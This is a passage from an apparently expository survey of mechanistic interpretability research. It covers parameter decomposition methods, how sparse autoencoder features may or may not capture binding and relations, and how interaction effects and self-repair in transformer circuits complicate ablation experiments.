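The result for all subcomponents shows only that they nearly add up to the original weights. The claim that about 205 of them are enough at each position depends on the row for importances above 0, where the model predicts about as well as it did 12% of the way through its training. Removing the supposedly unimportant subcomponents completely does more damage than removing random amounts of them, so as a group they still contribute something. Bushnaq and colleagues report that they could easily have gotten near-perfect scores by training directly for good predictions after complete removal. They regard this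 as a form of cheating, because the subcomponents could then reproduce the output without capturing more of the original computation.

The sparse autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on a single layer of GPT-4 recovered about 10% of that model's compute. VPD does about as well or better while replacing all the attention and MLP matrices in its model. But the two models differ greatly in size, and Bushnaq and colleagues note that the measure also depends on how efficiently each was trained.

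They made a closer comparison by training transcoders on their own model and replacing all four MLPs at once. VPD did less damage to the model's predictions for a given number of active parts, whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP or total active parameters. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while ordinary transcoders train on activations at each layer. When the team trained the transcoders on the final output too and tested all the methods in several ways, VPD no longer had a clear advantage. Its results did depend less on whether the test conditions matched the training conditions, while the transcoders tended to overfit to details such as whether each layer received the original activations or ones that already contained errors from earlier layers.

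VPD's subcomponents are about as easy to interpret as the latents of transcoders trained in the ordinary way, at least when the team ignores importances below 0.1. In the test, a language model has to find the one text, among several, that does not activate a subcomponent. VPD scored better than transcoders trained on the final output. Making more subcomponents available to VPD hardly changed the number it used.

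### Attention that several heads share

VPD's most distinctive results are about attention, which attribution graphs usually treat as fixed. An attention head gets its scores by multiplying a query matrix and a key matrix. If we write both as sums of subcomponents, the score that head h gives to position j from position i is

scoreʰᵢⱼ = Σ over all pairs (c, d) of (V_c · xᵢ)(U_cʰ · U_dʰ)(V_d · xⱼ)

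where c is a query subcomponent and d is a key subcomponent. The two outer factors depend only on what the pair reads from the residual stream, so they are the same for every head. The middle factor differs between heads. It also varies with the distance between the positions, because this model rotates queries and keys according to where they are in the text. A single pair can therefore direct attention in several heads at once.

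Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair like this for attending to recent tokens. Both subcomponents were important on more than 96% of tokens, and together they raised the scores of nearby positions in several heads, including an obvious previous-token head. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended there strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect. This experiment is better evidence that the heads share a function than the presence of a subcomponent's weights in several heads, because VPD's subcomponents cover all the heads in a layer by default and no loss rewards keeping one inside a single head.

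Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It responds about as strongly to "is" in "she is" as in "there is", but it usually matters only in phrases like "there is" and "it is". The difference comes from the key matrix, which has one subcomponent for "it" and another that responds most strongly to "there". The query subcomponent affects attention when one of these key subcomponents responds to an earlier word. Most of this happens in one head, with a smaller contribution from a second. The mechanism is fairly crude, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

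The heads still matter in these examples, even though they are not the parts. Each head applies its own softmax and copies its own information, so the same pair can have different effects in different heads. The team examined what the heads copied during previous-token attention and found weak signs that the heads were reading mostly different information from the residual stream.

### Rewriting an emoticon by hand

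If a subcomponent reads one direction and writes another, we should be able to change what it does by changing one of the two. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons. They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that were active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and had little or no activity on colons elsewhere. They replaced the write direction of one with a negative multiple of the direction that raises the logit for "o". The multiple had to be negative because the subcomponent's reading is negative on emoticons, and the two negatives cancel. The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

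The team compared the hand edit with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a standard technique that trains a small correction to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on 10 examples caused less disturbance than the hand edit in the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon, but more in text generally. With 947 examples, LoRA did better than the hand edit on both measures.

The hand edit needed no training examples, but finding the subcomponent meant decomposing the whole model. The team also used VPD to select the LoRA examples, picking text where the same subcomponent was important. They chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with them. The experiment shows that researchers can use a subcomponent to change a model directly and predictably, but ordinary training made the better edit when it had enough examples.

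### The cost of a full decomposition

VPD took a lot of compute even for a 67-million-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards. Based on its published dimensions, the causal-importance function has about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the model it analyses. VPD's training ran for 400,000 steps on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model. Each step runs the model several times because VPD has to search for damaging masks as well as test random ones.

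The method also needs careful tuning. If the importance loss has too much weight, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the model badly. If it has too little, too many subcomponents are active at once. The learning rates usually have to change for each new model. Researchers can check the result against the known mechanisms in a toy network, but not in a real language model, whose mechanisms aren't known. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) estimates that decomposing the largest models would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude.

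### Decomposing one task at a time

Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computation needed by decomposing only the mechanisms that a model uses on chosen inputs. Running the usual method on just those inputs doesn't work well, because a narrow set of inputs uses only some directions in activation space. The subcomponents are unconstrained in the other directions, so removing them may damage unrelated abilities.

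Targeted parameter decomposition trains on the chosen text and on general text at the same time. The leftover term holds every mechanism that the chosen text never uses, and it always stays on for general text. The method removes damaging amounts of this term on the chosen text, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the model's predictions on their own. A subcomponent that becomes important on general text still adds to the loss, which discourages side effects.

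When they applied this to the part of the four-layer model that handles CSS, a language for styling web pages, they needed about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. They found 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 in the full one. A model made only of these subcomponents had a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the original on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried. On English text, it mostly predicted "the". They could not remove only CSS from the model by deleting all 1,638, because many of them also work on other text. But they found individual subcomponents for things like indentation in CSS, and removing these made the model worse at CSS while leaving its performance on the other languages intact.

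They also tried a larger model with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. Python programmers usually abbreviate the libraries numpy and pandas as "np" and "pd", and the model had learned both abbreviations. A decomposition for these two cases found 248 subcomponents. Removing the ones specific to an abbreviation erased it and barely changed the model's predictions on other text (the KL divergence was below 0.01). When they ran the decomposition without general text, the subcomponents still reproduced the two abbreviations, but removing them had large effects on other text. The decomposition that Christensen and Smith made from two sentences could have the same weakness, although they found little effect on the unrelated examples they checked.

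In a more demanding experiment, Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the write directions of a "numpy" subcomponent and a "pandas" subcomponent. If each connects a library to its abbreviation, the swap should make the model mix up the two abbreviations. The model did complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text barely changed. Training doesn't reward subcomponents for working after such a swap, so this result is better evidence than good reconstruction. They tried two pairs of subcomponents and reported both. They point out that short memorised phrases are relatively easy to edit and that, if a model has several mechanisms for the same task, the leftover term might absorb some of them.

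### Tying weight components to features

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) scale to much larger models by dropping some of VPD's requirements. They train a sparse autoencoder together with a set of rank-one weight components, and pair each component with one latent. A component is on exactly when its latent is active. One loss measures how well the latents reconstruct the activations, and another measures how well the active components reproduce the weight matrix's output. Because the training signal comes from the matrix itself, it doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers.

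They tested the method on one matrix in each of three models, the largest of which was Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters. Each decomposition had an average of 32 components active per token. For the matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a language model found the odd one out 62% of the time using their components and 20% of the time using VPD's, which is the same as guessing. VPD's components were also far more redundant. The tokens that activated two different components had an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for the new method. Some of this gap may come from tuning, since VPD is sensitive to its settings and had never been applied to a model of this size. But adding the new local loss to VPD improved it, which suggests that a signal from the final output is a poor guide for decomposing a matrix deep inside a large model.

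Cao and colleagues also linked components across layers by checking whether one writes to the direction that another reads from. In GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing a name, their components matched several jobs that Wang and colleagues had assigned to whole attention heads. For example, a component for detecting a repeated name and another for induction both supplied information to a head that suppresses that name.

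The gain in scale changes what the components are evidence for. Cao and colleagues dropped the losses for adding up to the weights and for surviving removal because they found that these had mixed or negative effects. Their components reproduce what a matrix does on typical activations but need not add up to the matrix, and a separate encoder determines when each one is active. By their definition, an ordinary transcoder is also a kind of parameter decomposition. Their components may well be easier to interpret than VPD's, but they bring back the substitute network that parameter decomposition was supposed to avoid.

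## Can a sum of features record how they are related?

Suppose a network has one feature for a duck and one for a capybara, and represents a scene by adding the features of the animals in it. A duck sitting on a capybara and a capybara sitting on a duck then get the same vector, duck + capybara, because vector addition ignores order. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, use this example to argue that the "bag of features" picture behind sparse autoencoders may leave out how features are related.

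Adding a feature for the relation doesn't help, since duck + capybara + sits-on is the same vector whichever animal is on top. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE for GPT-2 in which some latents stand for relations, such as a person's city of birth. Swapping one of these latents for another made the model answer about the new relation 94.8% of the time. But the latents only identify which relation a question is about. They don't record the binding, which is the information about which thing fills which role or which property belongs to which thing.

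### An old objection and two replies

Wattenberg and Viégas note that researchers have asked since the field began whether networks can represent this kind of structure. In a 1988 paper, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are inherently limited in how they can express such relations. In their view, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. A network that represented a thought only as a set of active units would record the parts but not their arrangement.

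Paul Smolensky replied in 1990 with tensor products. His method gives a vector to each role as well as to each filler, the thing that occupies the role. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) explains it with the fraction 3/7, where 3 fills the role of numerator and 7 the role of denominator. To bind a filler f to a role r, we multiply every entry of f by every entry of r, which gives a matrix, f ⊗ r. The whole is the sum of these matrices:

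h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

The sums for 3/7 and 7/3 are different. If the role vectors are linearly independent, we can also recover each filler exactly.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued, also in 1990, that a whole can be composed of parts without containing them in the way that a sentence contains words, as long as there are reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and for getting the parts back. If we add up several tensor products and rotate the result, no single entry belongs to the 3 or to the 7, but we can still recover both, so on van Gelder's view the result is properly composed.

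### Putting each animal in its place

Wattenberg and Viégas describe a simpler method, matrix binding, which stores an ordered pair (x, y) as

r = Ax + By

where A and B are two fixed matrices. Let x be the animal on top and y the animal underneath. We can work this out in four dimensions, with duck = (1, 0, 0, 0) and capybara = (0, 1, 0, 0). Let A leave vectors unchanged, and let B move the first two coordinates into the last two places.

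| Scene | Plain sum, x + y | Matrix binding, Ax + By |
|---|---|---|
| Duck on capybara | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Capybara on duck | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

The inner product of r with duck, (1, 0, 0, 0), shows whether a duck is on top, and the inner product of r with B·duck, (0, 0, 1, 0), shows whether a duck is underneath.

The last step is still an ordinary sum, so Ax + By equals By + Ax. But exchanging the animals gives a different vector, Ay + Bx, so the operation as a whole fails Fine's permutation test. The matrices work like the slots in Bennett's theory of parts, and one animal can fill both, as in a duck on a duck, which is (1, 0, 1, 0).

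Tensor products give the same four numbers here. If we shorten the animals to (1, 0) and (0, 1) and use the same two vectors for the roles of top and bottom, the first scene becomes a matrix with columns (1, 0) and (0, 1). Written one after the other, these columns are (1, 0, 0, 1). For a fixed role r, f ⊗ r depends linearly on the filler f, so this is a special case of matrix binding.

Matrix binding can also record nesting. Pairing the stored pair (a, b) with c gives AAa + ABb + Bc, while pairing a with the stored pair (b, c) gives Aa + BAb + BBc. These sums generally differ, so the operation also fails Fine's levelling test, as it must to represent the structure of a sentence.

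A real network can keep the roles in superposition, like any other features, instead of reserving separate coordinates for each role. If A and B are random rotations in a large space, A·duck and B·duck will be nearly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues' result implies that the extra directions need few extra dimensions, but that long lists need many, because they make more features active at once.

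Transformers could do this with attention heads, since each head has its own copying matrix. In the induction example, a head left a trace of "Aunt" at "Sally". If that trace were identical to the ordinary "Aunt" feature, the sum at the second word would be the same for "Aunt Sally" and "Sally Aunt". Wattenberg and Viégas caution that the match with their formula is inexact, because a head's matrix has low rank and may be close to the identity, and because the network also applies nonlinear functions.

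### One concept, several latents

If networks bind this way, an SAE will find more latents than there are concepts. If m animals appear independently in the two positions, a good SAE trained on the vectors Ax + By will find 2m directions, one for each animal on top and one for each animal underneath. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features.

The latents still sum to reconstruct every scene, and each has a clear meaning. But the dictionary doesn't record that two of them are about ducks. In the example, duck-on-top and duck-underneath are perpendicular, just as duck and capybara are. The two duck latents are related because B turns one into the other, and B is not in the dictionary.

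*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in activation space, from its content, the thing it represents. Echo features are different vehicles that share part of their content. A complete list of vehicles can therefore omit how their contents are related.

Echoes could also explain why the best direction for detecting a property is sometimes a poor one for changing it. Suppose a layer adds Atᵢ₋₁, a transformed copy of the previous token's vector, to the current token's vector tᵢ, and v is the direction for toxic language. A probe trained at the end of prompts might learn Av, because the toxic word usually comes just before. Subtracting Av would then remove the trace of the previous word's toxicity but not any toxicity in the current word. An effective edit might have to change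 the vector by different amounts along v and Av.

Wattenberg and Viégas left open whether real networks do this. They pointed to some hints, such as a 2023 SAE with one latent for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. Feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary has several narrow latents in place of a broad one, could produce the same pattern without any binding.

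A network could also bind two contents directly to each other with the outer product xyᵀ, in which case every pair could have its own feature. With 1,000 animals, matrix binding gives 2,000 latents, while outer products give up to a million, most of them for pairs too rare for an SAE to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas report mixed evidence for tensor methods in real networks. A study of CLIP, which matches images with text, was largely negative, while a study of recurrent networks, an older design for processing sequences, found some signs of them. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that sums of fillers and roles can approximate networks' representations. This is weak evidence that networks use such sums, for the same reason that good reconstruction by an SAE is weak evidence that networks use its features.

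### How language models keep track of pairs

The best-known experiments on binding come from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. They gave LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta, short texts that placed, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city each person lives in. They proposed that the model adds a label, which they call a binding ID, to both members of a pair:

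activation at "Alice" = f(Alice) + b(1)

activation at "France" = g(France) + c(1)

The vectors b(1) and c(1) are the forms of the first label for people and for countries. Bob and Thailand get b(2) and c(2).

To test this, they estimated the difference c(2) − c(1) by averaging activations over 500 samples. They added the difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the labels and leave the countries where they are. They did the same for the people. The table shows how often the model's answers still matched the original text.

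| Labels exchanged on | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

After a single exchange, the model placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. After both exchanges, the labels matched again and the answers returned to normal. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Labels from other tasks often worked too. With three pairs, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33, labels from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71, compared with 0.88 for labels from the original task.

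This is good evidence that a network can store bindings by addition. But the sum of the "France" vector and the first label contains nothing about Alice. The relation between Alice and France depends on whether activations at two token positions match, so the network has to compare those activations. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that attention heads do this. If they do, retrieving a binding depends on a product, as it does when an induction head finds "Sally".

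Binding IDs are also difficult for an SAE to find. A binding ID only has to differ from the others in the same text, so it doesn't need a stable meaning that would show up as a latent. Binding IDs don't explain every case either, since Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

Their texts had only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups and found that language models combine three ways of retrieving an answer. In one of their examples, the first text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second text says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks about Ann. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token of the second text into the first, just before the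 model retrieves its answer. The new answer depends on what the copied vector contains:

- If it contains the position of the pair, the model should answer "jam", from the second pair.
- If it contains the name in the question, the model should answer "ale", which belongs to Ann in the first text.
- If it contains a pointer to the answer itself, the model should answer "pie".

They call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. To check that the pointer was more than a copy of the answer, they changed the second text so that its answer, "cod", was absent from the first. The model didn't output "cod" when they copied the vector at the same layer as before, but did when they copied it one layer later, after retrieval.

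In lists of 20, position almost alone determined the answer near the start and end, but it explained only about 20% of answers in the middle. There, the model's choices spread over neighbouring groups unless one of the other mechanisms made them more precise. The team then built a formula that adds a score from each mechanism. For Gemma-2-2B on one task, its predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's (1 means identical). A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely. The same general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

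The formula adds three terms that are not fully independent in the model. When the lexical and positional mechanisms pointed to nearby groups, the lexical effect became stronger and the positional effect weaker. The formula therefore summarizes the answers well, but it does not prove that separate parts simply add up.

Whether a network learns reusable labels seems to depend on its training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". They then tried to switch the answer by exchanging binding labels. This worked 100% of the time when any token could be a person or a property in training, 44% when each token had only one of these roles, and 23% when the vocabulary had only five tokens.

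They found a sharper contrast in a related task, where the network is given three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB and must complete a new example in the same pattern. The relation here is whether the third token repeats the first or the second, and the researchers tried to reverse it by swapping the average activations for the two patterns. The success rate of this swap fell from 98% to nearly zero as more tokens became tied to a single role in training, even though the networks still did the task almost perfectly on familiar kinds of text. A network can therefore give the right answers without a reusable vector for the relation.

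Networks without attention, which received the whole sequence at once, also reached 100% on both tasks in varied conditions. Li and Webb couldn't explain how these networks carry out the mechanism. The exchange shows that adding a vector is enough to change the relation, but it doesn't explain the computation that uses it.

### When a penguin turns off the bird latent

Binding concerns relations between things in a text, but concepts are also related to each other. The latent for a general concept sometimes stays off when the latent for a more specific one is active. For example, the latent for birds may be off when the latent for penguins is active, even though a penguin is a bird. This is called feature absorption, and *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) attributes it to the pressure for sparsity.

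For example, suppose a network represents an ordinary bird as b and a penguin as b + p, where b and p are perpendicular directions of length 1.

| Dictionary | Latents active for an ordinary bird | Latents active for a penguin | Total amount for a penguin |
|---|---|---|---|
| b and p | b | b and p | 2 |
| b and (b + p)/√2 | b | (b + p)/√2 | about 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly. The second uses fewer active latents, with a smaller total activation, so both common kinds of sparsity rule favour it. An ordinary SAE encoder can also produce it by having the bird latent read the direction b − p, whose inner product is 1 with an ordinary bird and 0 with a penguin. A researcher might call this latent a bird detector and then discover that it misses penguins, even though the network represents both kinds of bird with a shared direction.

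Sparsity can also favour latents for combinations. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a single latent for "red triangle" in place of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". Researchers usually treat this as a defect, because the combination is less basic than its parts. But it solves the binding problem. A picture of a red triangle and a blue square activates different combined latents from a picture of a blue triangle and a red square, while separate latents for colours and shapes would give the same four for both. However, 10 colours and 10 shapes need 100 combined latents instead of 20 separate ones.

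Some SAE designs try to preserve general latents. *Tree SAE* proposes one that learns a hierarchy. Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of latents, and the groups used in more of the reconstructions tend to stay general. According to *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), this reduces both absorption and the tendency to combine concepts, but it is unclear whether such designs can recover basic units of meaning.

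*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested whether latents behave like a bag of properties in ordinary phrases. If they do, "yellow shovel" should activate the latents for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". For 200 nouns, the researchers compared sentences like "This is a shovel" with versions that had up to five adjectives. They looked only at the latents active on the noun.

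Adding adjectives typically turned off 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents, and longer descriptions turned off more. Sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept the expected latents in artificial data made by adding known directions, so they can pass this test when the data really is a sum of features.

Absorption is probably not the main cause of the missing latents. A latent for yellow tools could take over from one for tools, but Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, lost latents in a similar way. In the middle layers, about 60% of the missing latents had been active at an earlier layer, which suggests that some of the information was still available to the model. Some of the loss may also be appropriate, because the activation at a noun helps to predict the next word, and an adjective can change which words are likely. The experiment shows that the set of active latents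 for a phrase is not simply the union of the sets for its words, but not whether the network or the SAE is responsible.

### Features that go round in a circle

A feature with a single direction can represent more or less of a property, but some properties have a different shape. The days of the week form a cycle, so one natural way to represent them is as seven evenly spaced points on a circle:

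day k = cos(2πk/7) u + sin(2πk/7) v

where u and v are perpendicular directions. Moving forward three days is a rotation by three-sevenths of a turn, and the same rotation works for every day. No single vector does this by addition, because the step from Monday to Thursday points in a different direction from the step from Friday to Monday.

Each day is still a sum of u and v, but neither amount means anything by itself, because we could rotate both axes and get different amounts for the same seven points. The meaningful unit is the whole circle, which needs two dimensions.

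An SAE can represent this circle with seven latents, one for each day. A single active latent would reconstruct each day perfectly, and the latents would be easy to label. But the list of active latents would not show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday, because that order appears only in the angles between the latents' directions. The SAE could instead use four latents, for u, v and their opposites, with at most two active at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) suggests that SAEs with different random starting values may split the same nonlinear feature in different ways.

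Bolik and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues, who found circular structures in language models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found helical ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites newer dictionaries designed for curved sets of activations, including block-sparse dictionaries, which turn latents on in groups. One group could then cover the plane of a circle. The activation would still be a sum of contributions from different groups, but each contribution could be a point in a small space instead of an amount of one direction.

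### The additive reply, and how to test it

The best defense of the additive view is to replace the plain sum of concepts with a longer list of features. The list can include features for a duck on top and a duck underneath, for the first and second labels in a text, and for the planes that contain circles. None of the experiments above found a relation that a sum could not store, and Feng and Steinhardt could switch relations just by adding and subtracting vectors. The linear representation hypothesis covers only storage, so it allows networks to use multiplication or rotation for retrieval.

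This reply answers the claim that sums cannot record relations. It also means that the parts are no longer simple concepts such as "duck", and that the sum alone doesn't explain how they are related. For that, we need the matrix that connects the two duck features, or the comparison that matches two labels, and both depend on the weights. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that an SAE's linear decoder doesn't guarantee that the features' effects add, so we also need to know what later layers do with the features.

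Wattenberg and Viégas propose a direct test for echo features. Researchers could collect latents that seem to represent the same concepts in different roles and look for one linear map that pairs up many of them. The map would also have to work on pairs not used to find it. In a space with d dimensions, any d linearly independent directions can be mapped to any d targets by some matrix, so a perfect fit to a few thousand pairs might not be evidence of echo features.

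If a map passed this test, using it to replace duck-on-top with duck-underneath, and capybara-underneath with capybara-on-top, should also make the model describe the capybara as being on top of the duck. If no such map exists, feature splitting or separate latents for each combination would better explain the duplicates.

A similar test could show whether SAEs capture binding IDs. Researchers could swap the labels only in the SAE's reconstruction, then only in the remainder. If the model's answers switched only when they changed the remainder, the network would still be storing the relation as a sum, but the SAE's dictionary would not capture it.

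## Do the effects of the parts add up?

Experiments that change one part of a network at a time depend on the assumption that the parts' effects add up. If removing one part lowers the output by 3 and removing another lowers it by 2, it is right to credit the parts with 3 and 2 only if removing both lowers the output by 5. Often the combined effect is different, and the difference can be large enough to make an important part look almost useless.

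### The interaction of two parts

Let f be any measurement of a network's output, such as the probability of a word. Write f(both) for its value when two parts work normally, f(first) or f(second) for its value when only that part does, and f(neither) for its value when neither does. The interaction of the two parts is

I = f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither)

If I is zero, each part makes the same difference whether or not the other is working, so their effects add. This is a numerical version of Wimsatt's condition that the parts neither reinforce nor inhibit one another. If I is positive, the parts' joint effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects, and if it is negative, the joint effect is smaller.

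Chen and colleagues sort the connections in a circuit into three kinds of gate. In an AND gate, a component responds only if it gets all of its inputs. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own amount. They built all three in a toy model where a component receives s, the sum of what two attention heads write:

- AND: each head writes 1, and the component computes ReLU(s − 1). I = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.
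- OR: each head writes 1, and the component computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s). I = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.
- ADDER: the heads write 1 and 1.5, and the component computes ReLU(s). I = 2.5 − 1 − 1.5 + 0 = 0.

The AND gate and the OR gate have identical heads, and both add up what the heads write. They differ only in the step after the addition. So the effects of a transformer's components on its answer don't necessarily add up, even though all the components add to the residual stream.

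### Why noising and denoising find different gates

Noising, which corrupts one part in a normal run, measures f(both) − f(second) for the first part. Denoising, which restores one part in a corrupted run, measures f(first) − f(neither). For an AND gate these are 1 and 0, so denoising misses the gate: restoring one input does nothing while the other is still corrupted. For an OR gate they are 0 and 1, and noising misses the gate because the other input is enough to keep the output at 1. For an ADDER gate they are equal, so both methods find it.

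Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives exactly I, so comparing the two kinds of experiment can separate the gates. Chen and colleagues find one circuit by noising and another by denoising. They label an edge AND if it is only in the noising circuit, OR if it is only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it is in both.

The search method also matters. A search that removes edges one by one, and leaves them out, will keep one input to an OR gate, because the second input becomes essential once the first has gone. The order of the search determines which one it keeps. Gradient methods estimate each edge's effect with all the others in place, so they miss both inputs. The combined method made circuits more repeatable. For the task of choosing a name, with 5,000 edges per circuit, pairs of circuits from a trained-mask method differed at about 510 more places with noising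 alone than with the combined method. For a gradient method, the increase was only about 15.

In a test of the labels on GPT-2 small, removing one or two edges that led to the same component had the effects the labels predict. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did little damage. Removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one.

The labels still depend on where the researchers set the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.10, and an edge has an effect of 0.11 under noising and 0.09 under denoising. The edge gets the label AND, although its interaction is only 0.02. Chen and colleagues found that if one circuit is much larger than the other, many ADDER edges get the wrong label, so they keep the two circuits about the same size. But if the sizes match exactly, the number of edges found only by noising must equal the number found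 only by denoising. Equal numbers of AND and OR edges would then be a result of the method, not evidence about the network.

The proportions they report vary with the search method. The one-by-one search found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges. The gradient and trained-mask methods found far fewer OR edges, and the trained-mask method also found few AND edges, so most of its edges were ADDER edges. ADDER gates had the largest effects on the output across the tasks they tried, which gives some support to treating effects as additive. However, two of the three search methods favour edges with large individual effects, and they divide an AND gate's effect among its edges, which makes it count for less.

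The gates also match what the heads do. In the name-choosing circuit, the inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different jobs. For example, an induction head needed both a previous-token head and a head that detects repeated tokens. The inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same job, which could substitute for one another.

### Inhibition and exclusive-or

Chen and colleagues also claim that AND, OR and ADDER gates are enough to represent any circuit. We can test this claim with two other simple gates. An inhibition gate responds to the first input unless the second is present. An exclusive-or gate responds to either input but not to both. In the table, "both" is the normal run and "neither" is the corrupted one.

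| Gate | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction | Noising finds | Denoising finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | both inputs | no inputs |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | no inputs | both inputs |
| ADDER | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | both inputs | both inputs |
| Inhibition | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | the second | the first |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | both inputs | both inputs |

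Switching on an input never lowers the output of the first three gates, as the table defines them. The same is true of any stack of these gates, because raising one gate's output never lowers the next gate's output. Inhibition and exclusive-or both need an input that can lower the output, so the claim is false unless an ADDER gate can subtract. If it can, ReLU(first − second) gives inhibition, and subtracting an AND gate's output from an OR gate's output gives exclusive-or.

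The sorting method would still mislabel inhibition and exclusive-or. It would give the two inputs of an inhibition gate different labels, and it would call exclusive-or an ADDER gate even though its interaction is the largest in the table. OR and inhibition both have an interaction of −1, so the interaction alone doesn't identify the gate either, and we need all four measurements.

Inhibition is common in the circuits researchers have studied. Examples include the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small and the latents for familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the table, the sorting should label an inhibitor's edge AND, and Chen and colleagues found edges from S-inhibition heads to name movers among their AND edges. A name mover could also be a genuine AND gate, because it needs both information about the names and the signal that turns its attention away from one of them.

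### When other parts make up for a missing one

OR gates matter because language models often keep working after researchers remove a part that seemed essential, as GPT-2 small did without its name movers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model could make another layer compensate, which researchers call self-repair. They also found that late MLP layers make the model's currently favoured token less likely.

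Some early studies tried to measure self-repair, in which other components make up for the loss of one. *Copy Suppression*, a 2023 study of one attention head, attributes 39% of the self-repair after the loss of the name movers to two heads that normally work against the predicted name and have less to suppress once the name movers are gone. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested ordinary text instead of a single task, replacing the outputs of individual heads in Pythia-1B with outputs from other text across a million tokens. Other components partly made up for many of the later heads, and the same was true in models of other sizes and families.

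*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures for the name-choosing circuit. Removing the three main name movers lowered the margin (the correct name's logit minus the competing name's) only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers and held the backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

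Ablating one part at a time can understate the importance of both a main part and its backup, because the backup compensates when the main part is removed and contributes little while the main part is working. Gong and colleagues prove that tests of single components in the intact network can't always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a part that does nothing. Testing pairs isn't always enough either. If each of three heads can do a job alone, removing any one or two of them changes nothing, and the effect appears only when all three are removed. Eleven heads have 2,047 single and joint effects, which is too many to test one by one in most studies.

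To solve this, they measure each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This growth combines all the interactions between a head and the removed set. They define the interaction using damage instead of output, which reverses its sign. The ranking put a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When they instead removed three other heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the network is damaged.

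The method needs someone to choose the main heads first. It also worked less well where nobody had already identified the backups. Across 12 further cases from four kinds of mechanism, the growth scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11, but the average agreement was weak (0.12, where 1 would be perfect).

### Are backups dormant or already at work?

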